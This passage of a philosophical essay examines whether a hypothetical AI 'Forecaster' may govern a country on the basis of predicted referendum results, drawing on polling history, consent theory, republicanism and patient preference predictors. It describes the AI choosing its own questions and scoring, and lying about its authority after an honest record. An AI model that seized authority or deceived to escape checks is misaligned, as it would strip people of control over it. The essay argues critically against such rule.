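Automated forecasting of referendums also has a short public record. *SwissRef*, a machine-learning program, had correctly predicted 16 of 23 Swiss referendums by February 2025. Its developer says that opinion polls are more accurate, but that the program can predict results up to two months ahead without surveying anyone.

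### Four steps in self-certification

A ruler that certifies its own claim chooses the question and the past cases to compare it with, makes the forecast, scores the record, and decides what authority follows. Of these steps, accuracy bears mainly on making the forecast.

Whoever chooses the question can settle the outcome before anyone makes a forecast. Suppose 58% of people would let the Forecaster govern for one year if they could dismiss it at any time, but only 40% would let it govern indefinitely. It could forecast both figures exactly and then report only the 58%. Governments choose favourable wording for real referendums too. Colombia's government asked voters whether they supported an agreement to "end the conflict and build a stable and lasting peace". Most voted No anyway, but only the vote could reveal that.

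Choosing the comparison cases is just as important, and a high success rate can't justify the choice, because the rate depends on which cases are counted. The same Forecaster can have a success rate of 97% on all the votes it has forecast, 80% on the close ones, and 100% on the five that most resemble a vote on its own authority.

Past accuracy is good evidence of the Forecaster's skill but weaker evidence of its honesty this time. The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but only if somebody will calculate it. The Forecaster had a reason to be honest in its first 200 forecasts, because a false figure would have spoiled its record. If nobody will hold the vote about its own authority, it has no such reason, and control of the government gives it a strong reason to exaggerate. A forecaster that was always honest would have the same record so far as one that was honest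 200 times in order to lie in this forecast.

People can disagree about which forecast was most accurate even when officials have counted every vote. Freshwater Strategy's *The Voice polling insights* (2023) claimed that the firm's final poll had come closest to the Australian result, with Yes at 39.8% against an actual 39.9%. That poll had found 33% for Yes, 50% for No and 17% undecided, and the 39.8% comes from dividing the undecided people in proportion. Bonham could not find the 39.8% in anything published before the vote. Both Freshwater Strategy and Newspoll had published a 40–60 split, so he treated them as tied and broke the tie in favour of Newspoll because it had left only 6% undecided. He made up the tiebreak after the result, which isn't ideal, but he had no poll of his own in the contest. He also said that if he ever penalised polls for having many undecided people, he would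 announce the rule in advance.

Pollsters have tended to judge themselves more kindly. Five days after the British referendum, YouGov's editor-in-chief wrote in *The online polls were RIGHT, and other lessons from the referendum* (Sayers, 2016) that the online polls, more than half of them YouGov's, had been right, "even though our last one wasn't". His argument has some basis, because online polls had shown a close race throughout the campaign, with Leave slightly ahead. But he replaced the test of the final forecast with one that YouGov passed. (Lenin did this in a far more serious way when he found fault with the party lists after the 1917 election.) A lenient measure can also make a whole profession look more accurate. Every pollster named the winner of Australia's 2025 election, but *Right winner, wrong margin* (Goot, 2025) points out that they misjudged the size of Labor's win.

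After the minaret vote, the Swiss minister Moritz Leuenberger complained that the director of gfs.bern had a "double monopoly". According to Swissinfo's *Leuenberger hits out at polling firm*, the director's firm had the contract to conduct the polls, and he alone got to explain on public television why they had failed. The national broadcaster stopped publishing the firm's polls until after the outside study at Zurich. Outsiders like these can set the measure before the vote and publish the misses. If they also register the question and the comparison cases beforehand, they can prevent much of the cheating in how those are chosen too.

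But outside scorers can't decide what authority a forecast gives the Forecaster, and a record of accuracy doesn't settle it either. Fisher and Renwick found 186 referendums in which a majority voted for change, but 80 of them failed because the rules required something more. In Italy in 1999, 91.5% voted for a change that failed because turnout was 49.6% and the law required 50%. Australia's constitution requires a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. So a forecast that 58% would vote Yes doesn't show that the Forecaster would win under rules like these. Somebody has to choose the rules and decide how certain a forecast must be. A 66.5% chance of winning was enough to make Remain the favourite, but few people would hand over a government on those odds. If the Forecaster sets these standards itself, it is judging its own claim, however accurate its predictions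 are.

### A forecast that removes its own test

Suppose the Colombian government had relied on the last two polls, which showed Yes at 62% and 66%, and implemented the peace deal without a vote. The polls would have been just as wrong, but nobody would have found out. Ministers could have kept saying that almost two-thirds of Colombians supported the deal, and historians might still believe it. People know about the error only because President Juan Manuel Santos held the referendum.

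The Forecaster proposes to use its forecast in place of the referendum, which Santos did not do. Its claim would then go unchecked, even though a vote could show it to be wrong. That possibility still sets the claim apart from Lukács's claims about workers, but it does little for people living under the Forecaster if they cannot make the vote happen.

It would help a great deal if someone other than the Forecaster could call the vote. For example, if opponents could force a referendum by collecting signatures, the forecast could still be proved wrong while the Forecaster governed. Vergniaud wanted a similar check on the Convention in 1792. The Forecaster's proposal doesn't include one.

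A forecast without a referendum also lacks a date. A pollster's prediction that 58% will vote Yes on Sunday can be checked on Sunday, but when the Forecaster predicts that 58% *would* vote Yes, it isn't clear how long the figure is supposed to last. In Chile, support for the draft constitution fell from 63% in one poll to 38% at the ballot box about seven months later. A government that had adopted the draft in January because of that poll could have been right about the public at the time and badly wrong by September.

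Officials could let the Forecaster govern for a year and then hold the referendum. That would test whether people accepted its rule by then, but not whether they would have accepted it at the start. A ruler can also influence the vote it forecasts, so the accuracy of a forecast made in office may partly reflect its power over voters. And if the Forecaster claimed to predict what fully informed people would agree to, there would be no vote to compare its forecast with.

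### Trusting an instrument without checking it

Defenders can reply that people rightly rely on unchecked predictions all the time. A nurse who reads 39°C on a thermometer doesn't confirm it with a second instrument, because somebody has already tested thermometers of that type against known temperatures. If only checked readings deserved belief, thermometers would be useless. In the same way, the defenders say, 200 checked forecasts entitle people to rely on the next one. Refusing to do so looks like Popper's view that past success is never a reason for belief, which is hard to live by.

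This reply succeeds for many questions. Suppose a town wants to know how a vote on parking charges would turn out, and the Forecaster has correctly called 60 similar votes. Even without a vote to check it, the forecast is probably good evidence of the result, especially if officials still hold one in ten such votes, chosen at random, to make sure the Forecaster stays accurate. Whether the town may *act* on the forecast without a vote is a separate question.

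The reply is much weaker for a vote on the Forecaster's own authority. People trust instruments within the range where someone has tested them. A thermometer that is accurate between 35°C and 42°C may be useless in an oven, and five similar votes don't extend the Forecaster's tested range very far. Engineers sometimes trust an instrument outside its tested range because they understand the physics behind it. The surprise result in Colombia suggests that nobody understands voting well enough to justify the same trust in the Forecaster.

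Thermometers also gain nothing from a high reading. When someone does profit from an instrument's errors, people usually insist on outside checks, which is why inspectors test shop scales. They repeat the tests because a scale that was accurate last year may have drifted, or the shopkeeper may have adjusted it. The Forecaster's record would justify some trust in its forecasts on other subjects, as a shop's good inspections justify some trust in its scales, but it wouldn't justify dropping outside checks on forecasts about the Forecaster's own authority, where it has the most to gain.

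People have to trust some things without testing them directly, because the test would destroy them. A carmaker can't set off the airbag it is about to sell, so it sets off others from the same production line and relies on them being alike. A referendum on the Forecaster's authority would destroy nothing, and there are no similar votes to sample instead. If the 58% is about right, the Forecaster would win the referendum and lose only the time and money needed to hold it.

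## The case that a prediction is not consent, however accurate it is

Suppose the Forecaster predicts every referendum to the last vote. An independent body chooses its questions and confirms that it publishes its real forecasts, and everyone in the country knows all this. Nobody would then doubt that 58% would vote Yes in a referendum on its authority. Many philosophers would still deny that the Forecaster has the people's consent, and some think holding the vote matters for reasons that have little to do with consent.

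### Giving permission and being willing to give it

Consent changes what other people may do. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) describes this change as a release from a duty. When Tom says yes, he releases Maya from her duty to leave his car alone, and a patient who says yes releases a surgeon from the duty not to cut her. The release covers only what the person agreed to. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one person into her home has not agreed to let anyone else in or to let her guest kiss her.

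Courts have enforced such limits even against people who meant well. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The operation went well. The Minnesota Supreme Court still held that operating without her consent would be an assault, because there was no emergency and the surgeon could have waited for her to wake up and asked her.

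Philosophers broadly agree about what consent does, but they disagree about what a person has to do to give it. On the behavioural view, she has to communicate it, for instance by saying yes, nodding or opening a door. On the mental-state view, it is enough that she forms a certain attitude, such as deciding to waive her claim that others keep out. If Tom makes that decision in private, Maya already has his permission, and telling her only lets her know about it. (Victor Tadros holds a position between these, on which Tom has to try to tell her. If he emails her and the message lands in her spam folder, he has still consented.)

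Tom Dougherty, who holds the behavioural view of consent, compares consent to promising, which requires communication. Kimberly Ferzan, who rejects that view, compares it to abandoning property, which she thinks a person can do silently. Renzo points out that choosing either comparison assumes an answer to whether consent requires communication.

On the behavioural view, predicted assent isn't consent, because Tom hasn't said yes, however certain Maya is that he would. Even an expressed yes may not be enough. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. They gave a researcher their opinion without authorising any AI to govern, just as Tom doesn't lend Maya his car by telling a pollster that neighbours should share.

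The mental-state view is more promising for the Forecaster because it allows consent that is never communicated. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach his son, but he doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks the father has consented and the son has not stolen, although the son has behaved badly. Renzo admits that many people will see the case differently.

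Renzo's own theory is more favorable to the Forecaster's defenders. He thinks consent is complete when one person has formed the right attitude and the other is sensitive to it, even if neither communicates. An AI that could detect people's silent decisions might therefore have their full consent without asking them.

But detecting a decision is different from predicting one. Suppose Tom decided on Thursday, without telling anyone, that Maya may use his car. Another neighbour, Priya, has never thought about lending hers but would say yes if Maya asked. A perfect predictor gives the same forecast for both, yet on the mental-state view only Tom has consented. Similarly, suppose 20% of voters have already decided that the Forecaster may govern, and another 38% would decide this only if asked. The forecast of 58% is correct, but even if silent decisions count as consent, only 20% have consented.

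A defender could reply that people have many attitudes they aren't thinking about. Priya believes that her car has four wheels even when she is asleep, and we can tell because she would say so if asked. She may well be willing to lend it in the same sense, but being willing to give something is different from having given it. If a rich woman would give a charity £1,000 as soon as it asked, the charity still can't take the money from her account.

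Defining consent so that willingness is enough would defeat much of its purpose. Renzo argues that the power to consent is valuable because it lets people shape their own lives, partly by controlling who may do what to them. If Priya's rights were waived automatically because she is generous, she would have no say in when to waive them and would lose the chance to be generous. Renzo notes that someone may want to lend a friend a car to show affection, and that giving permission achieves this even if the friend never drives it.

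### A predicted sale and a predicted marriage

Dworkin gives a different argument against treating a hypothetical agreement as a real one. He imagines poker players who discover midway through a hand that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in. Another refuses because he is about to win, although he would certainly have agreed to this rule if someone had raised it before the game. Dworkin accepts that throwing the hand in may be fair, but because the rule is sensible, not because the player would have agreed to it.

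On this view, "58% would vote Yes" at best draws attention to the reasons those people would have. If the reasons are good, the Forecaster's defenders can present them directly. Sometimes people would have no good reason for their answer. Dworkin's poker player might have accepted a bad rule in advance only because he was eager to play. He can admit that and add that he is lucky nobody insisted on the rule.

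Dworkin also gives the example of a man who owns a painting. On Monday the man doesn't know what it is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

This example doesn't settle the Forecaster's case, because Dworkin's buyer relies on an out-of-date answer, while the Forecaster predicts what people would say now. Dworkin says that the unconscious patient in his transfusion example has "lost nothing" by not being consulted. A defender of the Forecaster could ask what the owner would lose if the buyer took the painting on Monday.

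Suppose a buyer with a perfect predictor visits on Monday morning while the owner of a painting is in the next room. Neither of them knows what the painting is worth. The predictor forecasts that the owner would accept $100, so she leaves the money on the table and takes the painting. Under England's Theft Act 1968, this would not be theft, because it is not dishonest to take property in the belief that the owner would have consented had he known about the taking and its circumstances.

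But she wouldn't own the painting. If the owner learned its value on Tuesday, he could demand it back, whereas if he had sold it to her on Monday, he would normally have to live with his mistake. The prediction is equally accurate in both cases, and it affects how much anyone should blame her, but only a sale makes the painting hers.

Marriage shows the difference between predicted and actual consent even more clearly. A registrar with a perfect predictor finds that Leila and Ben would each say yes if the other proposed. She registers them as husband and wife and posts them a certificate. They may be delighted, and may later marry, but the certificate doesn't make them married, because neither has promised the other anything.

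Choosing a government is less personal than choosing a husband, as the Forecaster's defenders might say, so a government may need less from people than a marriage does. But this doesn't show that predicted agreement is actual agreement, which the Forecaster needs if it claims to rule by consent.

### Why people value choosing

A prediction could still give people most of what they want from choosing. T. M. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice*, a pair of lectures from 1986, looks at why people care whether outcomes depend on their choices. In his simplest example, a diner in a restaurant wants food he will like, and he is more likely to get it if the kitchen brings what he orders.

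This reason for valuing choice depends on how good the diner is at choosing and on the alternatives to letting him choose. Scanlon admits that he may know little about the cuisine, be drunk, or be too eager to impress his companions with his French. If a waiter could predict what he would enjoy better than he could, this reason would favour letting the waiter choose.

The example also separates two kinds of predictor. A waiter who perfectly predicts what the diner would *order* will bring him the tripe he would have ordered by mistake, while a waiter who predicts what he would *enjoy* will not. Doctors could face the same difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes hypothetical patients who refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. The Forecaster is like the first waiter because it predicts how people would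 vote, including their mistakes. Considering this reason alone, a perfect forecast is therefore exactly as good as a vote.

Scanlon gives two other reasons for valuing choice, and perfect prediction does much less to satisfy them. One is that choices express the people who make them. He wants to furnish his own flat and write his own lectures, although an expert might do it better, because he wants the results to reflect his taste and judgment. Suppose a husband has a perfect predictor buy his wife's anniversary present, and it picks the scarf he would have picked. She might reasonably be disappointed when she finds out, because the scarf doesn't show that he thought about her.

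The other reason is that having a choice is a sign of a person's standing. Where most adults choose whom to marry, a woman whose parents choose for her may find it demeaning because it suggests, even if they choose the man she would have chosen, that she is not competent to decide.

The expressive reason is fairly weak for voting. A ballot is secret, offers only a few options, and is counted with millions of others, so people can express themselves better by marching or writing. Standing matters more, since the vote is one of the main ways a country treats people as full members. But losing a choice is most insulting when others keep it, and the Forecaster would single nobody out if it replaced everyone's vote.

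### Getting the result and helping to cause it

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), distinguishes *correspondence* from *influence*. A decision corresponds to a voter's choice if the two match, and the voter influences the decision if her choice helps bring it about. If a dictatorship burns the ballots unread, a voter may still happen to get the result she voted for, which is correspondence without influence. If she votes in an honest referendum and loses, she has influence without correspondence.

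A perfect forecast ensures that the decision matches how the majority would vote, but it is less clear that it gives anyone influence over the decision. The decision does depend on what voters are like, because the Forecaster would have predicted a No if enough of the 58% had been inclined to vote No. But a farmer's decision to sell a cow may also depend on the cow's weight, and the cow does not take part in that decision.

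Unlike cows, voters can change what the Forecaster predicts. If it updates its forecast every day, and Maya persuades Tom that it shouldn't govern, the forecast falls by one vote. People under an updating Forecaster therefore have some influence, but they can't make it act on the new forecast.

Kolodny defends democracy because he objects to some people being set above others, and he thinks an equal opportunity to influence decisions is part of preventing this. He doesn't rest his case on the value of influence itself, because one citizen's share is so small. Lechterman doubts that arguments about hierarchy like Kolodny's apply to an AI. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It isn't a member of human society and doesn't demand social privileges, so its rule might not make any citizen inferior to another.

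That seems right for an AI that no human controls. But a real Forecaster would probably have owners and engineers who could change its goals, retrain it or switch it off. They would have much more influence over the government than anyone else, so Kolodny's argument would apply to them.

### Goodwill and the power to compel

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, makes an argument that applies even if no human controls the AI. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he discusses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he chooses. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, because she can do as she likes only while Torvald is willing to let her.

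Pettit applies the same idea to governments. A ruler may follow the people's wishes out of goodwill or because the people can compel the ruler to. The policies may be identical, but Pettit holds that people are free only if they can compel the ruler, because otherwise they depend on the ruler's goodwill.

A perfect predictor would be like a Torvald who knows what Nora wants before she says it. She would get her way more often, but she would have no more power over him. Such knowledge could even leave people worse off. Suppose they would put up with a tax rate of 40% but revolt at 41%. A ruler who has to guess might stop at 30% to be safe, while one who could predict perfectly could set the rate at 40%.

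The Forecaster's defenders could propose building it so that it has to do what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in medicine. Doctors must get patients' consent even when outsiders monitor them so closely that they couldn't mistreat anyone and get away with it. So protecting patients from a doctor's arbitrary control can't be the whole reason doctors must ask.

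If only the Forecaster's engineers can correct it, everyone else relies on the engineers' goodwill. If citizens can correct or dismiss it, they have the control that Pettit wants, but they need a way to decide together when to use it, and the obvious way is to vote.

### Wives who would vote as their husbands did

People have already defended denying others the vote by arguing that those votes would change nothing. James Mill argued in his essay *Government* (1820) that women didn't need the vote because almost all of them shared the interests of their fathers or husbands. In the 1910s, a pamphlet from the National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage urged American men to vote against women's suffrage. It claimed that 90% of women either didn't want the vote or didn't care, in effect that they assented to their own exclusion. It added that 80% of eligible women were married and could only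 "double or annul" their husbands' votes.

The prediction that wives would vote like their husbands turned out to be very accurate, at least in one place. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign of 1940. Among married couples in which both intended to vote, only about one in 22 disagreed. Someone who predicted a wife's vote from her husband's would therefore have been right about 95% of the time, which is close to the Forecaster's original record of 97%. (The sample came from a single county, so the national figure could have been somewhat different.)

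Excluding wives from voting might not have changed any election results. Suppose that in about 45,000 of a million married couples, one spouse votes Democratic and the other Republican. If the wife is the Democrat in half of those couples and the Republican in the other half, counting the wives' votes doubles each party's total. The husbands' votes would then predict the outcome perfectly, but hardly anyone today would accept that as a reason to deny women the vote.

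Part of the explanation may be that husbands and wives agreed because men dominated politics. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues drew that conclusion, and far more women than men reported discussing the election with their spouse. If that conclusion is right, the forecast was accurate partly because of an inequality that women's exclusion had helped to maintain.

John Stuart Mill, James's son, accepted the prediction but rejected his father's conclusion. He wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that most women would probably vote like the men of their class unless a question involved the interests of women as such, and that on those questions they needed the vote to make sure that anyone considered their interests. A 95% agreement rate in presidential elections could hide wide disagreement about married women's property or child custody.

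A perfect predictor would get those questions right too, so Mill's point about hidden disagreement counts only against imperfect forecasts. His point about security still applies, because a wife without a vote couldn't help vote out a government that ignored her, however well it knew what she wanted. This is Pettit's argument about Nora, applied to a real electorate.

The comparison with the Forecaster is imperfect because the law let men vote but not women, and much of the insult came from that difference. The Forecaster would exclude everyone, so the history of suffrage doesn't show that its rule would insult anyone in the same way. But that history does show that accurately predicting people's votes can be a bad reason for not letting them vote, even when their votes wouldn't change the result.

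### What people do besides reveal preferences

The arguments so far treat the 58% as a fact about people that a vote would only reveal, but taking part in politics may also change what people want. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025) examine proposals in which large language models predict people's views and stand in for them. They think current models are not accurate enough, but set that problem aside and ask what would be missing if the models worked well.

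They judge the proposals by six things that democracy does. It treats citizens as equals, lets them authorise and control those who govern, gives them a chance to take part in public life, helps people with opposed interests live together, lets citizens change one another's minds, and pools what they know. A good AI stand-in could help with some of these, since it might represent its owner more faithfully than a politician does, but people don't develop civic virtues by having an AI take part for them.

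Lazar and Manuali also object that such systems treat preferences as fixed, because a model extrapolates from a single survey of each person. Developers could fix part of this by surveying people again later, but people would still miss the chance to change their minds by dealing with others who disagree with them. Lazar and Manuali think these exchanges are valuable in themselves, as well as for the better-considered opinions they produce.

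A perfect predictor could forecast what people would think after such exchanges, but this helps the Forecaster less than it may seem. Suppose 45% of people support its rule today and 58% would support it after a six-week campaign. If the Forecaster takes office without the campaign, it rules without most people's support. The extra 13% would have changed their minds because of conversations they never had.

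Elections also help people accept defeat. Lazar and Manuali think that someone who sees her side lose a majority vote has a strong reason to accept the result, though a weaker one if her side always loses. Anyone can understand majority rule and check the count, whereas nobody can inspect how a language model reached its verdict. This matters less if everyone knows that the Forecaster is perfect. But the 42% would have had no campaign in which to make their case, and people may accept losing more readily when they have had that chance.

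They would keep AI out of formal decisions but let it help people find information, understand official documents and discuss politics.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues more broadly that most projects on AI and democracy try to improve how politics collects preferences and turns them into decisions, but ignore how it forms citizens. Its model is ancient Athens, where the assembly met about forty times a year and most male citizens served for a year on the council that set its agenda. Professional administrators could have decided faster, but citizens learned to govern by doing it.

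The essay also draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured America in the 1830s. Tocqueville thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but he valued them because they taught ordinary people to take responsibility for their decisions. He believed the French had lost this habit after centuries of centralised rule, so they were badly prepared to govern themselves when the revolution came. People who relied on a perfect Forecaster for fifty years might be just as unprepared if they ever needed to replace it.

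This argument supports juries and town meetings more strongly than a single referendum, since marking a ballot takes a few minutes and probably teaches people little. The Cosmos Institute says that few people today would credit their political systems with making them better at governing themselves, and it offers no measurements of how much participation improves anyone. Athens is also an awkward model, because only about a tenth of the people living there could take part, and the Institute acknowledges that the Athenian assembly voted to slaughter the population of Mytilene.

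What happened next at Mytilene supports the essay better than it seems to realise. Mytilene was a city that had revolted against Athenian rule, and in 427 BC the assembly sent a ship with orders to kill its men and enslave the women and children. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians had second thoughts by the next day. They debated the question again and narrowly reversed their decision, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre. (They still executed the leaders of the revolt.)

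A perfect predictor would have forecast the first vote. It could also have forecast the second, but only if someone had thought to ask it how the Athenians would feel after a night of knowing what they had ordered. If officials had acted on a forecast of the first vote, the citizens might have felt less responsible and had less reason to reconsider.

Lechterman describes a related loss that would remain even if people learned nothing from politics. Democracy lets citizens see their laws as partly their own work, and they might feel alienated from a world made by an AI, even one that always governed in their interests. He is unsure how much this matters and accepts that many people might give up that sense of authorship for a large reduction in injustice. Feeling at home in the political system may be a low priority for someone imprisoned for a crime he didn't commit.

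### What ordinary elections lack too

The Forecaster's defenders can reply that elections don't provide all of these things either. If Simmons is right about majority rule, a real referendum wouldn't give the Forecaster the consent of the 42% unless they had agreed beforehand to let a majority decide. Holding the vote therefore seems to make no difference to whether they have consented.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a majority vote amounts to everyone's consent. But the other 58% would actually give permission in a referendum, whereas without one they have only been willing to give it. A referendum would also let the outvoted 42% campaign, check the count, and try to win the next vote if the constitution provided for one.

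Another objection is that one vote almost never decides anything. Suppose a million people vote, and the Forecaster is imperfect again, with an average error of 2 points on either side of 58%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that Maya's vote breaks an exact tie is about one in ten million, and if the forecast is perfect, it is zero. So she seems to lose nothing when the Forecaster replaces her vote.

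This is a good objection to the idea that each voter has valuable personal control over the result, but it doesn't show that Maya's vote contributes nothing. When ten people push a car that eight could move, each of them helps to move it, although the other nine would have moved it anyway. The objection also doesn't address Pettit's argument, which is about what voters can do together. Officials could lose one ballot without weakening the voters' power over their government, but if they counted none of the million ballots, that power would be gone.

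Most people never consented to the state they live under, and this is the hardest objection for anyone who insists on consent. They were born there, and leaving is hard or impossible. David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) compares them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. It would be absurd to say that he consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard. Defenders of the Forecaster can ask why it should need consent if existing governments can do without it.

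Hume's point makes it very hard to argue that the Forecaster is illegitimate merely because some people haven't consented. But an existing state can base its authority on something other than consent, such as keeping the peace or letting people replace their rulers at regular elections. The Forecaster proposed to rule on the grounds that people would agree to it, so it can't defend itself by saying that agreement doesn't matter.

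Instead of claiming consent, the AI could claim that it would govern better than anyone else. Lechterman thinks that people who value democracy only for its results would have to accept this claim if it were true, and would even have a duty to hand over power. But even a perfect record of predicting votes is not evidence that the AI's laws would be good.

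## The case that predicted assent can justify action without being consent

Dworkin's doctor, who gives blood to an unconscious man, doesn't have his consent. But her confidence that he would agree seems to be part of what makes the transfusion right, because if she knew that he was a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse, she would have a strong reason to stop. A forecast that someone would agree can therefore matter morally without being consent. So even if the Forecaster is wrong to claim that it rules by consent, its 58% might still be one reason to act, which other reasons could outweigh, including the fact that somebody could simply ask.

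Bioethicists have worked on this problem for decades, because many patients can't answer.

### Guessing for a patient who cannot answer

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman who collapsed at home in cardiac arrest. Doctors kept her alive, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive. Less extreme cases are common. *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?* (Lamanna and Byrne, 2018) cites estimates that more than a third of elderly and psychiatric hospital inpatients lack the capacity to decide about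 their care.

In many countries, the rule for such patients is *substituted judgment*, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides into two parts. The first is a factual question about what the patient would decide in this situation if she were able to. The second is a moral claim that the people caring for her should follow that decision. S's husband isn't supposed to choose what he would want for himself, or even what he thinks is best for her.

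Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. Researchers test them by describing an illness to someone who can still decide, asking what treatment she would want, and separately asking her husband to predict her answer. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time in such studies. They did no better if they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. Lamanna and Byrne say that surrogates who are wrong have typically projected their own wishes onto the patient. In some studies, assuming that every patient wants what most patients want was as accurate as asking the surrogates.

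### From population surveys to a patient's own emails

If a crude rule can predict a patient's wishes as accurately as her husband can, a better rule might be more accurate than he is. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed using a database to predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. A doctor might learn, for example, that 90% of people like her patient would want a breathing tube. The family could treat this prediction as advice, or, more radically, it could replace their judgment.

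Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which facts predict which wishes, and so predict what patients who can't speak for themselves would want.

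The personalised version that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 would learn mainly from the patient. Developers would further train a large language model on his emails, social media posts, health records or interview answers. Replying to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the group say they have not yet finished and tested a prototype. They imagine one that could support its prediction with evidence, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. The family could then judge how much that email should count.

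Earp and colleagues also hope for high accuracy. They mention the digital twins built from two-hour interviews and say that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But that 85% is relative accuracy, adjusted for people's changes of mind, and the relatives' 68% isn't adjusted, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

### A first test in Switzerland

Starke and Jox, two of the proposal's critics, complained in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that nobody had tested a preference predictor, and then helped to build one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

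The researchers trained three models. One used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. They tested each model by fivefold cross-validation, training it on four-fifths of the participants and checking its predictions on the rest, then repeating this until every participant had been in the test group. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

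To judge that figure, we need to know how well a simple rule would do. Another analysis of Swiss answers to the same European survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, found that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation. The two samples may differ somewhat, but if the share was similar in both, a doctor who assumed that everyone wanted resuscitation would be right for about 65 patients in 100, compared with about 71 for the best model. The model would be a useful but modest improvement on a rule that requires no data about the patient.

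A single accuracy figure also gives equal weight to resuscitating a man who didn't want it and letting a man die who wanted to live. The first man may suffer but can refuse next time, whereas nobody can correct the second mistake. A hospital might therefore reasonably prefer a less accurate model that makes fewer mistakes of the second kind.

The survey also raises doubts about the answers the models learn to predict. Only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and people who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. Even a model that predicted these answers perfectly would reproduce the misunderstanding. Since binding consent requires knowing the crucial facts, some of the answers might not have counted as informed consent even if respondents had given them to a doctor.

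### Group statistics and unwelcome reasons

Some philosophers think a predictor could be accurate and still use the wrong kind of evidence. Nathaniel Sharadin compares this problem to a standard puzzle about courts. One company owns 99% of the blue buses in a town, and a blue bus kills a man. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, although 99% is far above the level of proof civil cases normally require. Predicting S's wishes from her age and religion might similarly treat her as a member of a group rather than as an individual.

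Defenders of the predictor, including Wendler, reply that relying on it doesn't require assuming that people's backgrounds determine their choices, and that it can include individual evidence whenever there is any. They also point out that courts presume the defendant isn't liable unless the evidence shows otherwise. There may be no such presumption about whether a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia should go on a ventilator. When no option is the default, they see no reason to exclude any evidence.

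This is a good reply for medicine, but it doesn't work for the Forecaster, because politics does have a default. Nobody has authority over a country until something gives it to them. So the Forecaster, like the person suing the bus company, has to overcome a presumption with only a statistic.

Stephen John makes a different objection, that a predictor may rely on reasons the patient would reject. Suppose Jane is an elderly, devout Catholic, and her age and faith both help predict what she would want. She might accept her faith as a reason for choosing a treatment but resent anyone who used her age. The defenders answer that the predictor uses her age as evidence of her wishes, not as a reason for treating her a certain way. They imagine a patient who didn't want anyone to consider her birthplace, though including it would raise the chance of giving her the treatment she wants from 55% to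 75%. They think including it serves her autonomy, even though it goes against her wishes about how others should decide for her.

That distinction is odd, because telling people how they may decide on your behalf also looks like a use of autonomy, and one that many people care about. But the defenders agree that a patient's objection to the predictor is an important reason not to use it, so the distinction makes little difference in practice.

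Most people don't seem to object to such predictions. In the largest survey on the question, nearly 80% of patients wanted doctors to use a predictor if it would make their surrogates more accurate. Of all patients surveyed, 54% wanted their families to receive the prediction as information, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

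### The right treatment and the patient's choice

The defenders assume that giving S the treatment she would have chosen respects her autonomy. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, disagrees, because respecting autonomy isn't the same as delivering the right treatment. He thinks predictors may still be worth building for other reasons, such as honouring a patient's identity or making decisions easier on her family.

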